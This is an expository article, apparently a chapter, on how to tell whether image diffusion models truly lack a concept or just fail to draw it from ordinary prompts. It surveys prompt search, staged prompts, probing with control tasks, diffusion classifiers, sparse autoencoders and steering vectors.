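SeedSelect's results are good evidence that many rare categories were still in the network, but a successful prompt would be stronger evidence. The starting noise contains thousands of numbers, so a search guided by photographs could put part of the missing picture into them. Running the same search with an empty prompt would show how much the noise contributes. SeedSelect also has to repeat the search for each new prompt, and it still drew extremely rare concepts poorly.

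### A tea cup of iced coke

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked three leading models of the time, Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and SDXL, for "a tea cup of iced coke". All three drew the coke in a glass. If a model can draw a tea cup and iced coke separately, which is easy to check, a missing concept can't explain the failure. The researchers suggest that the glass, which the prompt never mentions, displaces the tea cup because iced coke usually appears with a glass in the training data.

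They had GPT-3.5 suggest more such pairs and tested each of 499 pairs with five prompts, generating four pictures per prompt. For 272 pairs, all 20 pictures were wrong, and the researchers judged that an unmentioned concept had displaced a requested one in 173 of these. They then split SDXL's denoising into two phases. The prompt contained only the concept that tends to disappear, such as the tea cup, in the first phase and the whole request in the second. With this method, SDXL drew more than half of the 173 pairs correctly in at least one of 20 pictures.

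Some of that improvement is probably luck. A pair that SDXL draws correctly 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Even with the same method, it would then have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 20 tries. The new method could also repeat its second phase up to three times. But two other systems made little progress on the same pairs, which suggests that luck explains only part of the improvement.

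Displacement is still a problem, and *DCR* (2026) addresses it in requests such as a snowy beach or a rainbow at night. It estimates the direction denoising would take if the prompt emphasized the rare part less, and removes the component of the guidance that points in that direction.

### Starting with an easier picture

Huberman and colleagues turned staged prompts into a general method, the one that produced a wolf and a bat at midday by starting with a dog and a bird. For "A lion is doing a handstand", Huberman and colleagues proceed like this:

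1. GPT-4o receives the prompt with 20 worked examples, and produces a short explanation of what conflicts in the request.
2. It also writes a sequence of up to three prompts and picks the steps at which to switch. According to its instructions, steps 3 to 6 settle the shape and pose, and steps 7 to 10 the object's identity and material. A substitute must match the target in shape, size and visual function.
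3. For steps 1 to 4, the image model receives "A man is doing a handstand in the park", and for steps 5 and 6, a man in a lion costume doing the same.
4. For steps 7 to 50, the prompt asks for a lion doing a handstand in the park.

The choice of substitute matters more than the exact timing of the switches. When the researchers began the midday scene with a rat instead of a bird, the early layout had nothing flying in it, and the final picture showed a sitting wolf with bat wings. Moving the switches by one step made almost no difference, though switching much too early brings back the original conflict and switching much too late changes only details.

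On 100 difficult prompts, the method raised FLUX.1-dev's average score from 44 to 62, as graded by GPT-4o on a scale from 20 to 100. That is a large gain, but 62 corresponds to about 3 on the underlying five-point scale. A picture gets a 3 when it has the right subjects but important attributes or actions are missing or wrong.

The method in the last column of the earlier table alternates between two prompts instead of switching once. Park, Kim and colleagues have a language model replace the rare object with a more common one that suits the attribute, so that "a hairy frog" becomes "a hairy animal". The image model alternates between this prompt and the original, then finishes with the original. The alternation lasts 5 of the 50 steps for a rough shape and 40 for hair. The method correctly produced a violin with an ax-shaped body and a diamond-shaped durian, which had both failed after careful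 paraphrasing.

They also give a mathematical argument for why mixing helps. Imagine a graph with one axis for furriness and another for the kind of animal. The model's pictures of a "furry frog" are centred in the right place but spread 20 times too widely along the furriness axis. Its pictures of a "furry dog" have the right spread, but their centre is 10 units away along the animal axis. If the frog prediction gets a weight of 0.8 and the dog prediction 0.2, the centre moves 2 units towards the dog while the spread falls from 20 to about 2.2. The distance from the correct distribution (the 2-Wasserstein distance, a standard measure) is then

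√[2² + (2.2 − 1)²] ≈ 2.3,

compared with 20 − 1 = 19 for the frog prompt alone. This calculation assumes from the start that the model's furry frogs are centred correctly. It can explain why mixing brings out a vague capability, but it can't tell us whether a particular model has one.

If staged prompts reliably produce the concept, the generator isn't missing the capability, but it may still use separate procedures for different subjects. For the ape, a tester could start with a prompt for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, then switch to the ape once the hand has taken shape, if the diffusion model allows changing prompts partway through. Even if the final picture is right, the extra thumb may have come from a procedure that works only for men, with the later steps just adding fur. Success with a single reworded prompt is stronger evidence against separate procedures, as long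 as the new wording doesn't mention a person.

### The failures that remain

Huberman and colleagues sorted the failures of their method by cause. They attribute 63.3% to an unsuitable substitute, 33.3% to a limitation of the image model and 3.3% to bad timing. They don't report counts, but the percentages would fit 19, 10 and 1 out of 30 cases.

In many of the cases where the substitute was unsuitable, such as a man welding without a mask, correcting it by hand produced the right picture. A tester who had stopped after the automatic attempt might have wrongly declared the combination missing.

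The failures that the researchers blame on the model include a man jumping into an empty swimming pool and a compass with the points North, South, South and West. These failures persisted even with prompts the researchers considered suitable. A missing capability would explain this, but so could interference or fragmentation. For the pool, interference seems at least as likely as a missing capability, since pools that people jump into usually contain water.

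The 33.3% is also a share of the failures that remained after staging, so it doesn't mean that a third of unusual requests are beyond the model. If there were only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 17% to 53%.

### Setting a search budget

The evidence that a generator lacks a concept is only as strong as the search for prompts that could produce it. The tester should decide how many prompts to try before looking at any pictures, because someone who expects failure can easily give up early.

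The number of pictures per prompt depends on the lowest success rate worth finding. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a prompt that works 20% of the time needs 14 pictures, one that works 10% of the time needs 29, and one that works 5% of the time needs 59.

For a fixed number of pictures, it is often better to try more prompts than to generate more pictures per prompt. Suppose that one in ten sensible prompts works, and that a working prompt succeeds half the time. If a tester divides 300 pictures among 5 prompts, the chance that at least one prompt works is only 41%. With 20 prompts it is 88%, and 15 pictures per prompt are plenty to notice a working one. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Twenty paraphrases from one language model are not, so it's better to mix prompts from several people and models.

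For the ape, a reasonable search might use 20 pictures from the original prompt, 15 from each of twelve rewordings and 15 from each of six staged sequences, or 290 in total. If 1% of ape pictures have an extra thumb by accident, we should expect about three flukes in a search this large. So, as with a promising pair, we should rerun whichever prompt or sequence seemed to work, say for 20 pictures, and count only the new results. Ten successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 30%, still far above the accident rate.

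The tester should also run the same kind of search on a few combinations that the model can draw only with help, like the welder without a mask. If the search fails to find working prompts for those too, its failure with the ape is only weak evidence that the model can't draw it.

The write-up should include the model version, the guidance scale, the seeds, every prompt with its switching steps, and the number of successes for each. It should also name the language model that wrote the prompts. In the tests by Park, Kim and colleagues, the score for unusual properties was 89.4 with substitutes from GPT-4o but 81.9 with those from a small Llama model. If nothing works, the write-up should report "0 successes in 290 pictures from 19 prompts and sequences" rather than "the model can't draw this".

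Even a thorough search can miss a concept that the generator is able to draw, if no ordinary prompt produces it. Kang et al. (2025), in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, got rare concepts to appear by increasing the variance of the text embeddings inside the network, which a tester with only a text box can't do.

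## Probing the model's internal activations

A tester who has a model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it draws. Most commercial generators don't allow this, but open ones such as Stable Diffusion do. If a model draws a blue sphere when asked for "a red sphere", the activations may show whether the network held any information about redness while it produced the image.

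The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from the model's activations without changing the model. A good probe can show where and when the information is present, and whether the network stores it in the same form in different contexts.

### Training a probe

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

probability of red = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

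Here h is the list of activations from one layer, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels. The weights define a direction, and the further h lies along it, the higher the probe's probability that red is present. With more than two classes, the formula becomes softmax(Ah + b), where A has a row of weights for each class.

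Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) applied the whole procedure to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Beyond Surface Statistics*. They tested whether the denoiser separates the main object from the background and represents depth, although its training data included no depth information.

1. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps, each with its own prompt and starting noise.
2. Two existing vision models supplied the labels. One outlined the main object and the other estimated how far away everything was.
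3. After removing corrupted and otherwise unsuitable pictures, they had 617 left. They used 246 for training and 371 for testing.
4. They trained a separate probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers (where regions of the image exchange information) at each of the 15 steps. That makes 240 probes for each property.

At the last step, the probes' outlines of the main object scored 0.85 on average for overlap with the labels, where 1 is a perfect match. They already scored 0.84 at step 5, when the picture still looks like noise to a person.

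The text encoder is the other place to look. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, used single nouns as prompts and trained probes to predict how people had rated each object on 229 attributes, such as whether it is dangerous. They tested the probes on nouns left out of the training. This matters because a probe trained on other pictures of a bear may predict its ratings just by identifying the bear. Probes on the last layers of the text encoder, CLIP, predicted the ratings best. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the denoiser mainly turns the information from CLIP into a picture. This is hardly surprising for an attribute like danger, since a denoiser can draw a bear without representing whether it is dangerous.

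For the red sphere, we would learn little from a probe on the text encoder, because the prompt contains the word "red" and almost any encoder will keep a trace of it. A probe on the denoiser would be more interesting, but the prompt reaches the denoiser too, through cross-attention, so the probe may learn to detect the word rather than the colour. Withholding the prompt is one way to avoid this. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes probes on denoisers that received noisy pictures and an empty class label. A developer could do the same with computer-rendered shapes, including the red spheres that the model can't draw.

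*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the features inside a diffusion model, reports that geometry and colour features are most active at different denoising steps, so a colour probe that fails at one step is worth trying at others.

### Checking the probe

High accuracy can come from the probe instead of the network, because a flexible classifier with enough examples can learn almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with this problem in a language model. Their probes predicted parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these nonsense labels. They call the difference selectivity:

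selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the second could have memorised nearly all of them.

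To adapt this to an image generator, a tester could label every kind of object "red" or "not red" at random, so that all cups count as red and all lamps as not red, whatever their actual colour. If a probe scores 95% on the real colours and 60% on the random labels, most of its success depends on colour information in the activations. If it scores 95% and 90%, the result is inconclusive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise says that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe has used the relevant structure or a spurious pattern.

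*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to this method because the activations themselves may help the probe learn the random labels. If a layer identifies each object very clearly, even a simple probe can attach an arbitrary label to it. A low selectivity score would then understate how much the network represents.

A second check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. When Chen and colleagues did this, the highest overlap score for the main object was only 0.30, compared with an average of 0.85 for the trained network. The check is necessary because a probe can also succeed on a random network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that, with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying property of the input. In their simulation, a probe recovered a point's two coordinates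 almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 units wide.

### From cubes to cylinders

A probe can detect red accurately even if the model uses separate procedures to draw red in different contexts. Researchers can test for this by training the probe in one context and testing it in another.

Suppose a developer records two numbers from one layer of the denoiser. In two imaginary models, the averages are:

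| | Red cube | Blue cube | Red cylinder | Blue cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate directions** | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| **Shared direction** | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) |

Individual pictures scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in each number. In both models, a probe trained on cubes learns to use only the first number and treat positive values as red. The averages are two standard deviations from the dividing line, so the probe gets about 98% of new cubes right. But in the model with separate directions, the first number averages close to zero for cylinders of either colour, so the probe does no better than chance on them.

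| Trained on | Tested on | Separate directions | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | Cubes | 98% | 98% |
| Cubes | Cylinders | 50% | 98% |
| Cylinders | Cylinders | 98% | 98% |
| Cylinders | Cubes | 50% | 98% |
| Both | Both | 92% | 98% |

The last row shows why mixing the contexts is a mistake. A probe trained on both shapes can add the two numbers together and get 92% right even when the model has no common direction for red. Anyone who saw only that figure would probably conclude that the model represents colour in general.

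Before testing in the new context, the tester should subtract that context's average activation. Suppose the first number were 3 higher for every cylinder in the shared model. Red cylinders would average 5 and blue ones 1, so the probe would classify most cylinders of both colors as red. Its accuracy would drop to about 58%, even though the direction would be the same.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for how often such a probe fails. Their own example is a shape probe that learns from red objects and meets blue ones:

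error in the new context ≈ Φ(−α × d / 2σ)

α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. d is the distance between the two class averages in the new context, σ is the scatter along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the invented example, d/2σ is 2. If α were 0.5, the probe would still classify 84% of examples in the new context correctly, even though the directions would be 60 degrees apart. The angle is therefore worth reporting along with the accuracy.

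Real networks often fall between the two imaginary models. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied 46 networks that recognise images. They measured the direction from two to three separately for dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They always found a consistent direction within a single kind of picture, but the directions for different kinds matched better than chance in only 46.9% of cases. The figure was 18.3% for the change from dry to wet and 81.7% for ancient to modern.

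They call this pattern fragmented linearity, and it varies a lot between networks. In one network trained on labelled categories, the direction for dots had an average cosine of 0.50 with new pairs of dot pictures and 0.04 with pairs of finger pictures. In SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, the figures were 0.68 and 0.28. Networks with stronger directions within each kind of picture also tended to have better agreement between kinds. None of the 46 networks is an image generator, so these results make fragmentation in generators plausible but don't demonstrate it.

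The random-network check applies to transfer too. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with identical layouts in two styles, underwater and Wild West, and trained probes to read the positions of people and animals. With a trained recognition network, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. With an untrained network, it was 0.51 and 0.23. A correlation of 0.23 across styles would therefore not be evidence that a network had learned anything.

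Separate procedures would explain a probe's failure to transfer, but so would superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has activations, so their directions overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that under superposition a linear probe can work perfectly on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones, even though each concept's direction stays the same. In the paper's example with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a linear readout needs about 20,000 activations, while a suitable nonlinear method needs only about 920. A typical transformer layer has 4,096, which is enough for the nonlinear method but too few for the linear readout.

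A probe may also have learned something specific to its training context, such as the way light falls on a cube. Training it on several shapes and testing it on another makes this less likely. If a probe trained on cubes, cylinders and cones reads colour from those shapes but not from spheres, while a probe trained on spheres reads their colour well, separate representations become a much better explanation for the failure.

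### Readable but unused

If the probe transfers perfectly, the model represents red in the same way for cubes and cylinders, at least in that layer, but it may not use this representation to draw. It could be that no later layer uses the information. Or all objects could share one signal for "red", while the model uses separate sets of components to color cubes and cylinders red. The shared signal could come from the text encoder, since "a red cube" and "a red cylinder" contain the same word.

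Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the information a probe could read from a network with the information the network used. They trained a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches, to count black squares and rectangles, and it reached 100% accuracy on counts from one to ten. A separate set of activations in the network, the CLS token, collects information from the patches and produces the answer.

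Huang and Chang trained probes to read the count from different layers. They also used activation patching, which copies activations from one picture's run into another's, to see whether the output changed. In the middle layers, the probes read the count poorly from the image patches that contained objects. But when Huang and Chang copied one object's activations from a picture with two objects into the same place in a picture with one, the network's output changed to two. In the final layers, the probes read the count from those patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect. The count was also easy to read from the CLS token in the middle layers, but copying that token changed the output only in the final layers.

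The pattern held across 20 pairs of pictures, though the copied activations didn't always transfer the full count. When the original picture had four objects, copying three of them into a picture with one never produced the answer four. The study covers one network and very simple pictures, and it concerns recognition, not generation. But it still shows that we can't tell from a probe's accuracy which activations matter.

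Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in an image generator. They adjusted Stable Diffusion's activations until the probe predicted a different position for the main object, then let the model finish the picture with the same prompt and starting noise. The object usually moved, with a median overlap of 0.69 with the new position, against a baseline of 0.46. This worked when they changed the first five steps. Changing later steps didn't move the object effectively, although the probes could detect its position just as well there.

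This also limits what a developer can conclude from a probe about a failed picture. If the model is asked for "a red sphere" and draws a blue one, the colour probe might detect red in the early steps and blue later. That pattern would fit interference, but the early signal might be only a copy of the word "red", unconnected to anything that colours spheres.

### Recognising without drawing

A diffusion model can also act as a classifier without any extra training. It has learned to predict noise with the help of a caption, so the right caption should make its predictions better. To test whether the model recognises a red sphere:

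1. Take a picture of a red sphere and add a known amount of random noise, n.
2. Have the model predict the noise with the prompt "a red sphere", and again with "a blue sphere".
3. Repeat this at many noise levels, using the same noise for both prompts.
4. Choose the prompt with the smaller average error, where error(c) = average of ‖n − ε(c)‖² and ε(c) is the prediction with prompt c.

This diffusion classifier measures whether the word "red" changes the prediction for a sphere in the right direction. Guidance magnifies that change, so it is useful only if the direction is right.

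The tester should do the same with a picture of a blue sphere, because the model may favor one of the prompts regardless of the picture. If "red" does better relative to "blue" with the red sphere than with the blue one, the model can tell the spheres apart, even if "blue" comes out ahead both times. *Same Layout, Different Count* applies a similar measure to number words.

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion in this way on ten datasets with 33 tasks. The newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, is the best at drawing combinations, but it averaged 39% while the older ones reached 43%. It did best on spatial positions. On counting and recognising objects, the diffusion models did worse than CLIP, which learned to match whole images with captions.

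The style of the pictures seems to be part of the reason. Jeong and colleagues had each model generate its own test pictures, which three people checked. On these pictures, models that were better at drawing a kind of scene were also better at recognising it, with a correlation of 0.77. When Stable Diffusion 3 Medium classified the other models' pictures instead, its accuracy fell by up to 38% for pairs of objects and by 33% to 40% for colours and positions.

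Some noise levels are also much more useful than others. The prompt hardly affects the prediction when there is very little noise, and the picture is unrecognisable when there is too much. Jeong and colleagues used 5% of each dataset to learn how much weight to give each level, and another 5% for validation. This raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score from 63% to 98% on a task that requires matching colours to shapes. Without that adjustment, a tester could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the concept, when the levels were just badly weighted.

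The correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence about whether a model can recognise what it can't draw, because the main analysis used only pictures that the models had drawn correctly. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got only 6 of its 400 pictures right in the position task, which leaves almost nothing to test. For the red sphere, the developer would have to supply the picture, preferably in a style close to the model's own.

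If the model passes, the word "red" has some appropriate effect on spheres, so the model is less likely to lack the concept entirely. But the noisy picture already contained a red sphere, and cleaning up a patch of red is easier than adding one. Passing at high noise levels, where little of the colour is visible, would be better evidence that the model could draw a red sphere.

### Searching for missing concepts

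All these tests start with a concept that someone already suspects is missing. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps without choosing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few items in a large dictionary. Many of the items correspond to something recognisable, such as a palm tree. They trained theirs, which had a dictionary of 32,000 concepts, on activations from DINOv2, a separate network for analysing images, so they were examining the generators' pictures rather than the generators' own activations.

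They took 10,000 real pictures with captions, had four generators draw a picture from each caption, and compared how strongly each concept appeared in the two sets:

δ = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in real ones)

The function σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no difference. A concept counts as suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included wooden backgrounds, palm trees and shadows under animals. Some gaps were specific to one model. For example, Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three models drew. The scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had a correlation of 0.82, but the correlations between 1.5 and the other two models were only 0.41 and 0.46. Concepts that were rare in the real pictures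 tended to have larger gaps.

The evidence doesn't show that image generators "cannot produce" unseen concepts, as one of the study's headings puts it. The score measures what a model draws from ordinary captions, and many captions from the internet don't mention everything in the picture. If a photograph of a garden includes a bird feeder, a generator given only the word "garden" may leave out the feeder even if it can draw one. Teotia and colleagues measured separately what a model does by default and what it can do when asked. A suppressed concept is a good candidate for the prompt search and the probes, because the model may well be able to draw it.

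The method can also miss real gaps. Dictionary activations are never negative, so, going by the formula, a concept whose activation averages less than about 2.2 in the real pictures can't score below 0.1, even if it is completely absent from the generated ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, like linear probes, do badly when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, so a dictionary item that responds to an extra thumb on a person might not respond to one on an ape.

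## Steering the model past the prompt

A probe can show that a network contains information about a colour, but not that the network can use it in a picture. A tester can check whether it can by steering the model, which means changing its activations while it is generating. Chen and colleagues did this to move objects in Stable Diffusion's pictures.

The usual method adds a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations of one layer:

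new activations = old activations + α × v

Here v is the vector and α sets its strength. Suppose a model draws a blue sphere when prompted with "a red sphere", but draws a red one when the tester adds v at some layer. The weights haven't changed, so the layers after that one must be able to draw a red sphere when they get suitable input. The fault is therefore earlier, in how the model turns the words into input for those layers.

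This reasoning fails if the vector itself supplied the missing concept. That risk is small when the vector comes from the model's own response to prompts, as in the work of Park and colleagues, but larger when an optimiser fits the vector to pictures of the target, as Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues did.

### Small blue circles

Park and colleagues trained small diffusion models on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. Then they asked the models for small blue circles. Each prompt was four numbers rather than words, three for the amounts of red, green and blue light and one for the size. Blue might be (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).

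Early in training, the models responded to the unfamiliar request by drawing something close to a familiar kind of picture. If size differed more than colour in the training pictures, for example, they drew small red circles. Later, the pictures shifted quite suddenly towards small blue circles. The researchers suspected that the models could already draw the new combination at that point, even though the ordinary prompt still gave the wrong picture. To check, they tried two ways of making saved copies from different stages of training draw it.

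One was overprompting, which means asking for a more extreme colour than any in the training set. They tried five versions of blue, from the ordinary (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and kept the best score. The other, a linear latent intervention, changed the embedding of the request:

h′ = h + α × h_blue − β × h_large

In this formula, h is the embedding of the request for a small blue circle. To get h_blue, the researchers embedded a very strong blue and took the part of h that points in that direction. They got h_large the same way, using a large size. They tried four values each for α and β.

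With the ordinary prompt, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others kept failing. Both interventions worked consistently across the runs, but only from about 6,000 steps onward.

Keeping the best of several settings gives the interventions an advantage. If all five versions of blue had a true success rate of 50%, and each produced 32 pictures, the best would score about 60% on average. But this kind of luck can't raise a success rate from near zero to near 100%. The interventions had the same advantage before step 6,000, when they didn't work.

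The latent intervention is particularly good evidence because it contains little information about the target. It only strengthens or weakens parts the embedding already has, without showing the model a small blue circle, and a choice among 16 settings amounts to four bits.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to vary size and colour independently, and then learns to connect the prompt to that ability. If so, a denoiser from early in training might work well with a better embedding module, the part of the network that converts the prompt into an embedding. To test this, they put the embedding module from the end of training into earlier copies of the same model. In some runs, the hybrid could draw small blue circles at about the time the other interventions began to work. In others it couldn't, so the two kinds of learning aren't always split so neatly between the denoiser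 and the embedding module.

The gap between when a model gains a capability and when prompts can elicit it can be much longer. The researchers trained a model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, leaving out women with hats. After 2 million training steps, a prompt for a woman with a hat still tended to produce a woman without one. With a latent intervention, the model's accuracy began to rise at around 500,000 steps.

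Steering can also overcome interference. In the red-triangle experiment, where half the captions omitted the word "red", overprompting produced blue triangles with 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps. The ordinary prompt was still failing in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) later reproduced much of this in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, using a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. They gave each concept its own axis, trained networks to copy points from clusters along those axes, and tested them on a point that combined all the concepts. Even a one-layer linear network first learned the concepts that differed strongly or varied a lot in the training data. Deeper networks sometimes moved towards the combined point, turned back towards a familiar cluster and then approached the combined point again.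 The theory predicts that accuracy on an unseen combination can rise, fall and rise again, and they also observed this in a text-conditioned diffusion model. A single copy of a model may therefore have been saved during the dip, so it is worth testing several if possible.

### How far steering can make up for bad training data

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues asked how much they could damage the training data before steering stopped working. Their pictures show one coloured shape partly covering another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". Three possible shapes in each position and six ordered pairs of different colours make 54 combinations, and the full training set had 1,000 pictures of each.

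They measured reachability, the share of pictures that contain the target combination under a given method, separately for prompting and steering. For steering, they learned a vector from examples:

1. Take pictures of the target combination and choose a starting prompt.
2. Add random noise to the pictures and have the model predict it, with a vector v added inside the network. At first, v is all zeros.
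3. Adjust v to reduce the error, without changing the model's weights:

   L(v) = average of ‖n − ε(c, v)‖²

4. After 5,000 adjustments, start from new random noise and generate pictures with v in place.

In the formula, n is the added noise and ε(c, v) is the model's prediction given the starting prompt c and the vector v. Ordinary training reduces the same error, but here only the vector can change. The researchers added the vector either to the text embedding or to the bottleneck, the layer in the middle of the denoiser where the image is most compressed.

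With the full training set, prompting and steering through the text embedding both reached over 90%. Steering at the bottleneck was less reliable, especially when the target differed from the starting prompt in several ways. Removing only the target combination from the training set did little harm, and the models usually still drew it from an ordinary prompt.

The researchers then made one feature rarer while keeping the total number of pictures about the same. Reachability fell gradually until the feature appeared in about 1% of the pictures (some 540 of 54,000), and then dropped sharply. Steering usually held up better than prompting. The difference was most striking in models trained without any pictures of a square in front. Prompting these models failed to produce a red triangle behind a green square, but steering through the text embedding succeeded more than half the time. Their training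 pictures showed squares only in the back, partly covered by another shape, so the models had to draw a complete square after training only on partial views.

Steering also helped when two features always occurred together. In one training set, every blue shape in the back was a circle and every circle in the back was blue. Steering separated the colour from the shape with moderate success, but prompting couldn't.

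Missing words in the captions were harder to overcome. When the captions gave fewer than two of the four features, average reachability was below 30% even with steering. The models usually got the features in the captions right and the others right about as often as chance. They could still draw, say, a red shape in the back, since the training set was full of them and some came up by luck. But the vector couldn't select that colour reliably, even though the optimiser had fitted it to pictures with the right colour. Reachability can therefore be low for a feature that the model often draws.

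The researchers found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 200 example pictures for each concept. Steering improved its pictures of beakers but often did little for "a person walking left". The training captions include "walking" more than 3.4 million times and "walking left" only 431 times. Some of the people it drew turned to the right after steering, although none of the example pictures showed that. For a rainbow in black and white, steering sometimes produced a grey arc, but it also removed some rainbows and turned others into something like wood grain.

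Adding one fixed vector also assumes that a concept changes along a straight line. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested this on FLUX.1 models with series such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They prompted for each stage with the same starting noise, recorded the activations, and found that the middle stages lay off the line between the two ends. Images steered along that line tended to stay at the first stage and then jump to the last, while steering along a learned curve gave a smoother progression. Both methods recovered the ends, so a straight vector may be good enough for red but not for an intermediate stage like slightly wavy hair.

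### Can a vector supply the missing concept?

The main objection to steering is that an optimised vector may contain information that the model lacks. For the square in front, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted their vectors to pictures of the exact combination that was missing from training. These vectors can hold much more than the name of a combination. Choosing one of 54 combinations takes less than six bits, whereas the vector for the text embedding has 10 × 512 = 5,120 numbers and the one for the bottleneck has 128 × 8 × 8 = 8,192. The picture itself has only 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288.

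*Textual inversion*, a well-known precedent from *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), finds an embedding for a made-up word from three to five pictures of an object, while the model's weights stay fixed. The model can then draw that particular object in new scenes. If the object is somebody's own teapot, the details of its shape can't have come from the training data, so they must be in the embedding. The model still contributes a great deal, including the ability to draw handles, spouts and glazed surfaces.

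Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models*, studied how such embeddings work. They optimised 4,800 of them for 40 concepts, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 and two models that recognise objects. Each search began at the embedding of an existing word and had to stay nearby:

distance from the starting word ÷ distance from that word to its nearest neighbour ≤ δ

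With the limit δ set to 0.5, the existing word nearest to each new embedding is still its starting word, yet these embeddings worked about as well as those found without a limit. For example, an embedding close to "cat" could make Stable Diffusion draw a red vase. The researchers found working embeddings for arbitrary concepts near every starting word they tried.

These embeddings resemble adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an input that cause a large change in the output. In one case, a search for a sombrero began at "strawberry". When the researchers cut off the later layers of the text encoder, Stable Diffusion drew a strawberry, and the sombrero appeared only with the final layers in place. Most of the embeddings also failed when the researchers translated them for another model. (They call this pattern "fracturing", but it concerns the embeddings that produce a concept,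 not the separate procedures in FER.)

The red vase shows that an optimiser can reach a concept by a route that has little to do with the meaning of the words. It doesn't show that a vector can create a concept from nothing, because Stable Diffusion can draw vases anyway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related problem, in which an intervention on part of a network's activations can produce the expected output through a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use. If this happened with the red sphere, the weights would be able to produce it, but the successful vector would be little evidence of how the model colours cubes.

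Optimised inputs can get useful behaviour even out of an untrained network. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, placed a few optimised vectors before sequences of coin flips, and even untrained networks became good at predicting a biased coin. But the method couldn't make a network trained on single coins predict optimally when each sequence came from one of two coins with opposite biases.

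Optimisation doesn't always succeed with images either. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested it on models edited to forget a concept. They recovered the concept in 71.2% of pictures after one editing method and 0.6% after another. Together with the failures on missing captions, these results make it unlikely that a vector alone can make a model draw every concept, but they don't show how much the vector contributed to a particular success.

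### Four controls

The most useful control is to learn the vector in one context and apply it in another. For the red sphere:

1. Collect pictures of red cubes, cylinders and cones, and pair them with prompts that don't mention colour, such as "a cube".
2. Optimise a single vector for all three shapes.
3. Add that vector to the prompt "a sphere", without further adjustment and with new starting noise.
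4. Count the red spheres, and check that the background hasn't turned red as well.

The optimiser's training images don't include a red sphere, so it can't store one in the vector. Using several shapes is safer than using one, as with a probe. For the extra thumb, a tester with an open model could learn the vector from pictures of men and apply it to apes.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a more general reason for this kind of test. Researchers sometimes learn a map between a network's activations and the steps of a proposed algorithm. In the paper's experiments, a flexible enough map gave an almost perfect match even for networks that couldn't do the task. The paper recommends checking whether such maps work beyond the data used to learn them.

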